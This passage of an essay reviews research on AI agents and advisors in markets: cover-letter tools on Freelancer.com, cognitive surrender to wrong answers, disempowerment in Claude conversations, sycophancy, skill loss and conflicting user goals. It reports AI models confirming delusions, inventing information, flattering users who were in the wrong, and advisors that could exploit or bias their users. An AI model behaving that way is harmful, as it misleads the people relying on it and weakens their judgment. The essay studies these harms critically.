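Firms can also respond to an AI agent with their own AI, which is the real-world version of the upgrade game. There is very little evidence about how this turns out. Shefska told PYMNTS that car dealers are investing in sales chatbots that follow up with potential customers around the clock. He expects dealers to welcome CarEdge's agent because it saves them hours of fruitless haggling.

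VentureBeat's sponsored article describes a more hostile response. It says large phone companies and insurers have invested in neural networks that recognize AI callers, and that some firms ask callers for a personal anecdote before discussing a discount. The article names none of these firms and cites no source, and its sponsor has a commercial reason to make Pine AI's opponents look formidable.

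If firms use such tests, the tests will probably inconvenience people too. A tired person who phones about a bill may give up when asked for an anecdote, while an agent can repeat one that the customer gave it. A firm that recognizes an AI caller could also offer it worse terms, as people did to players labeled "AI" in the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues.

### When everyone can send a good application

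An advisor that helps one person stand out may stop helping when everyone has it. The best measurements of this come from hiring. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with a cover letter. In April 2023, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a letter to fit the job post. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

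The data cover 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs over eight months, an average of 51 bids per job. Almost two-thirds of eligible workers tried the tool during the study period, and it wrote about 17% of all letters. Cui and colleagues measured how well each letter fit the job by comparing its distinctive words with those in the job post. They estimated the tool's effect by comparing workers who had access to it with workers who didn't.

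Workers who used the tool sent letters that fit the job much better, by 1.31 standard deviations. Access to the tool also raised a worker's chance of a callback by about 5%, for example from 10% to 10.5%. Cui and colleagues consider the callback result only suggestive, because it didn't hold up under all their checks.

Employers soon paid less attention to the letters. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, starting in the first month. The drop was larger among experienced employers, who may have been quicker to notice that good letters had become common. Careful writers who didn't use the tool were also worse off, because their letters lost value.

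Employers relied more on the site's reputation score, which summarizes a worker's past jobs. The score's correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. This favors established workers over newcomers, who have no past jobs to show and might once have made up for that with a good letter.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of people hired or in their wages. The tool mainly seems to have changed how employers chose among workers. It probably saved workers time, since most sent the AI's letter with little or no editing. A given worker was more likely to get a job offer after spending longer editing the AI's letter, though workers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them better.

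The employers in this study read the bids themselves, in an order that the site based on reputation, so the results show how AI-written applications fare with human readers, not with AI screening. Cui and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which applicants' use of AI made screening less accurate. But automated screening may not be bad for applicants. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which job seekers did better when an AI interviewed them than when a person did.

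The number of applications can also cause problems. Cui and colleagues mention that LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in job applications in one year, which many people blame on AI. Freelancer.com had some protection because it limited free members to 6 bids a month and members on the cheapest paid plan to 50.

Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents could cause this kind of congestion in many markets. A car buyer who sends agents to ten dealers may find a better price, but if every buyer does this, each dealer gets ten inquiries for every car it expects to sell and has less reason to answer them carefully. Dealers might then ask for a deposit before they negotiate, or give their best prices only to people who come to the showroom.

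### Who kept the gain

The table sorts these cases by who benefited in the end.

| Case | Who kept the gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comet on Amazon | Users kept their access, as of September 2026 | Court rulings, but no data on savings |
| Muse on Amazon | Amazon took it back | Amazon's block |
| Memory modules on Pricewatch | Sellers took back part of it | Margins of 12%, compared with a predicted 3% to 6% |
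| Instant Checkout | Retailers kept control of the sale | Low sales and OpenAI's change of plan |
| AI-written cover letters | Neither side as a whole | No change in total hiring or wages |
| CarEdge, Pine AI and DoNotPay | Unknown | Mostly company claims |

None of these cases clearly shows both sides spending more and gaining nothing, as they do in the upgrade game. The cover letters come closest, but the tool saved eligible workers effort at no extra cost. The contest between Pine AI and the phone companies might be a better example if anyone published figures on it.

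Pricewatch was more successful against sellers' tricks than a single shopper could have been. The sellers got most of their customers through its list, so they had to accept its cap on shipping fees. Amazon doesn't depend on Muse for customers and could block it overnight. An agent that brought a store a large share of its customers would be much harder to block, but the company behind it could then charge stores for access to those customers.

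## Studies of reliance on AI advisors

An advisor that knows the car buyer well enough to protect them can also predict how they will react to its own advice. The buyer then deals with two AIs that predict them too well, and they trust one of them.

Being predictable does no harm in itself. In the matching game, the person lost 1 whenever the counterpart guessed correctly, because the counterpart won whatever the person lost. But if an advisor earns a tenth of what the buyer saves, a better prediction of what the buyer wants makes both richer. The new position is therefore better than the old one mainly when the advisor's maker gains from the buyer's success. Keeping the advisor's data away from sellers also helps.

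The buyer can also leave a bad advisor, though dependence may make this harder. Suppose the buyer would pay $11,000 alone and $10,500 with the advisor. If the advisor's maker takes more than $500 through fees or biased advice, the buyer does better without the advisor. After years of relying on it, the buyer may have forgotten how to haggle and would pay $11,400 alone. The maker can now take up to $900. A rival advisor that gets the same $10,500 price for a $50 fee would cut this to $50, however much skill the buyer has lost. But the buyer has to notice that something is wrong, and most people in Project Deal who had a weaker delegate didn't notice.

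A second opinion could help people notice when an AI advisor is wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* describes Moot, an app in which five AI personas debate a user's life choices and vote. If five advisors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five are the same model with different personalities, they may make the same mistakes, and the vote could be little better than one advisor's answer.

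### Records of real conversations

For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leads a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Someone's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

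| Type of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column includes moderate cases as well as severe ones. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

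The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, the AI wrote complete romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending such messages and said the words weren't really theirs. Others acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed, for example by ending relationships, and most of them still believed the theories when the conversation ended.

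Among the conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. The ability to leave is therefore weak protection against a misleading advisor, because users who believe the advisor have no reason to leave.

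Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

The rates are rough. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they missed any regret that a user felt later or told someone else about, but many conversations with potential for harm probably caused no harm. Claude's classifications were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. On a scale of only four levels, though, an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one, so the 8% figure could be quite inaccurate.

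### Accepting wrong answers

Experiments can show more directly what happens when an advisor is wrong, because the researchers control its answers. In *Thinking, Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

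People consulted the AI on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with access were also more confident than those who worked alone (77% versus 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of the AI's answers "cognitive surrender".

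Even so, access to this very unreliable AI raised average accuracy. If the AI is right with probability h and people react to it in the same way, their expected accuracy in percent is

31.5 + 39.5h

which is higher than the 45.8% for people alone whenever h is above about 0.36. The threshold is this low partly because the AI's wrong answers were the ones that many people would have given anyway. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, since deferring to a system with better judgment can be the best choice.

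The formula is much less reassuring if the advisor has a motive to mislead, because someone who accepts four out of every five wrong answers is easy to exploit.

Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, tested whether incentives and feedback would help people reject an AI's wrong answers. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a chance at a $20 prize for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the AI's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, which suggests they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious of the AI. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the AI was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% of those they did without AI.

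The car buyer has a lot of money at stake but gets almost no feedback, since nobody tells the buyer afterward that the dealer would have accepted $9,000. An independent service could provide some feedback by checking a sample of past purchases.

These results seem to conflict with the chip-trading experiment, in which people often ignored or edited good advice. The puzzles had a single right answer, and the AI explained its reasoning, so a wrong answer could look convincing. In the trading game, people had their own sense of what was fair. How much people defer may depend more on the kind of question than on the quality of the advice.

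### Advice from an AI that knows the user

A personalized advisor might have more influence than the general chatbot in these puzzles. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 992 people talk with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long survey about the person's life and personality, and the third's had no information about them.

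Most of the results are reassuring. After the last session, participants took a test in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People with a personalized AI did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions than the others did (the differences were 0.05 and 0.07 standard deviations). People whose AI remembered them accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions (0.17 standard deviations), though the researchers didn't correct this result for multiple comparisons. Personalization also didn't make people feel closer to the AI, a feeling that grew over the five days in every group.

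The groups differed more in what they told the AI and whom else they would ask. Everyone revealed more about themselves as the days passed, especially people whose AI remembered them. That group and the group without personalization became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose AI had the survey profile stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI with a profile of its user seems more like a machine and is therefore less of a substitute for a person. Every group used AI, so the experiment can't show that AI caused the decline in comfort.

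The AI also had only five days and a survey to learn about each person, while Gwern's guardian angel would learn from years of someone's email. The experiment shows that giving an advisor personal information doesn't automatically make people defer to it. But this AI wasn't trying to exploit anyone, so we can't tell from the experiment what a disloyal advisor could do with that information.

People also follow advice from an AI that hardly knows them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in Britain, in which participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about subjects such as health, careers and relationships. Later, 75% of these participants said they had followed its advice. The figure was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes advice, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. The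 advice didn't improve their well-being, but it may still have been sound, since the benefits of a good decision about a job can take more than a few weeks to appear.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a longer trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. It reports that emotional support from AI changed people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it.

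### Flattery

An advisor can also harm its user by agreeing too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did when answering similar requests for advice. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

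In one study's most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering AI or one that was willing to disagree. Those with the flattering AI felt about 25% more in the right, or roughly one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment, whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference.

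Everyone in the live experiment talked to an AI, so the results measure the harm of flattering AI advice relative to franker AI advice. They don't show whether a flattering AI leaves people worse off than getting no advice or asking a friend, who may also take their side.

In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This finding is especially relevant to negotiation, where a buyer facing a more capable AI needs help considering the dealer's point of view. If the buyer says that $11,900 sounds fair, a flattering advisor will agree, when it should be working out how low the dealer would go.

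Flattery could persist even if no company wants it, because AI developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people rate flattery highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't much change how often such replies appeared, though using raw user ratings would probably have been worse.

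### Skill after the help ends

The buyer's fallback also depends on whether people get worse at a task after an AI has done it for them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some people solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, and others solved them alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

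People who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, while the others solved 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The AI users also skipped more problems (20% versus 11%). But the researchers had excluded anyone who got too few early problems right, and AI help made it easier for weak participants to avoid exclusion. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. Among the 585 people analyzed, the AI users solved 71% and the others 77%, a smaller difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

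How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about as many as people who had worked alone. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 made high-school students worse at doing math on their own, although a version designed to tutor them did less harm.

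*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm. Participants diagnosed the cause of a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it without help. Earlier access to AI modestly improved the results of less educated participants and didn't hurt anyone else's. Both studies may be right, because this one asked about the same problem the AI had helped with, so people could use what they had already learned. Liu and colleagues gave people new problems, which required a skill they hadn't been practicing.

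Both studies measured results soon after the AI was removed, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of use. Shaw and Nave cite a study of doctors whose unaided performance declined after they regularly used AI during endoscopies, but Liu and colleagues call that study's evidence largely correlational.

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Most people buy a car so rarely that they have little haggling skill to lose. They have more to lose if they stop checking whether an advisor's recommendations make sense, because they need to be able to judge recommendations to choose an advisor and to know when to stop using it.

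### When the user wants two things

Even a loyal advisor that never flatters needs a way to choose which of its user's wishes to serve. In an online discussion of Gwern's guardian angels, one reader objected that conflicting desires can't easily be ranked. The reader gave the example of a person addicted to sports betting, where it is unclear whether the agent should find better odds or help the person stop.

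Suppose the gambler bets $2,000 a month and loses an average of 5%, or $100. An agent that finds better odds might reduce the loss to 3%, saving $40. But if better odds tempt the gambler to bet $4,000, the average loss rises to $120. An agent that helps the gambler stop saves the whole $100, but it overrides what the gambler is asking for at that moment.

An agent trained to imitate a gambler, as in Gwern's design, would learn the gambler's betting habit from years of bets. Forethought's guardian angel would instead aim for what the user will endorse later. Either agent could be described as loyal. The guardian angel seems better for an addict, but an advisor that talks to someone all day can influence what they later endorse. Forethought acknowledges that people may find such a system paternalistic, and suggests presenting it as a way to catch silly mistakes.

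A reply in the same discussion was that users could set the agent's rules themselves and revise them with experience. The gambler could set a limit of $100 a month on a calm day, when the urge to bet is weaker. Any reduction would take effect at once and any increase after a week. The gambler would still control the limit, but a late-night urge to bet more would have to last a week before the limit rose.

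This works fairly well for gambling because an agent can count the money. It works less well for another of the objector's examples, a person whose marriage is ending. That person may first want help staying committed and later want help leaving. A rule written at the first point would treat a sincere change of mind as a lapse. A waiting period doesn't solve this problem either, since the advisor could spend it arguing for one side.

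For decisions like this, the advisor could lay out the options and ask what matters to the user without recommending either. Sharma and colleagues say an AI can avoid disempowering people by redirecting them to their own values or asking for consent before judging. But a buyer who asks whether $10,500 is a fair price needs an answer about the price.

Companies could also set some limits that users can't change, such as refusing to place bets for people who have asked for help with gambling. This would protect users who write bad rules for themselves. It would also let the company decide which of its users' desires count, and a company sponsored by a bookmaker might allow those bets.

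### Doctors and lawyers

People already rely on experts whose advice they can't check. Sharma and colleagues compare AI advisors with doctors, who control access to medicines and shape what patients believe about their own health. A bad doctor could exploit this power. The medical profession therefore trains doctors in ethics and requires them to respect patients' choices and act in their interest, rather than expecting patients to become doctors. Similarly, a client may tell a lawyer the lowest settlement they would accept, which is as sensitive as the car buyer's $12,000 limit. Dependence alone is therefore a weak objection to AI advisors, and the important question is whether they have comparable duties that someone enforces.

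The comparison with doctors and lawyers also fails because a guardian angel would be with its user all day. A doctor may see a patient for half an hour a year, and a lawyer usually handles one dispute at a time. The guardian angel would know more about its user than any single professional does and have far more chances to influence them.

A second AI app may be less likely to catch the first one's mistake than a second doctor would be, because apps with different names may run on the same model. A second doctor has a reasonable chance of catching a mistake because the two doctors may have trained at different hospitals and treated different patients. A buyer who wants an independent opinion should at least choose an advisor from another company, and for an expensive decision, might also ask a person.

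The largest difference between human and AI advisors is scale. A careless doctor harms only their own patients, while a bad update to a popular model could affect millions of people within days. Scale also makes an AI easier to test. An auditor can give a model the same case thousands of times, changing only the customer's income or the sponsor, but can't do this with a lawyer. If the auditor finds a bias, the company can correct it for every user at once.
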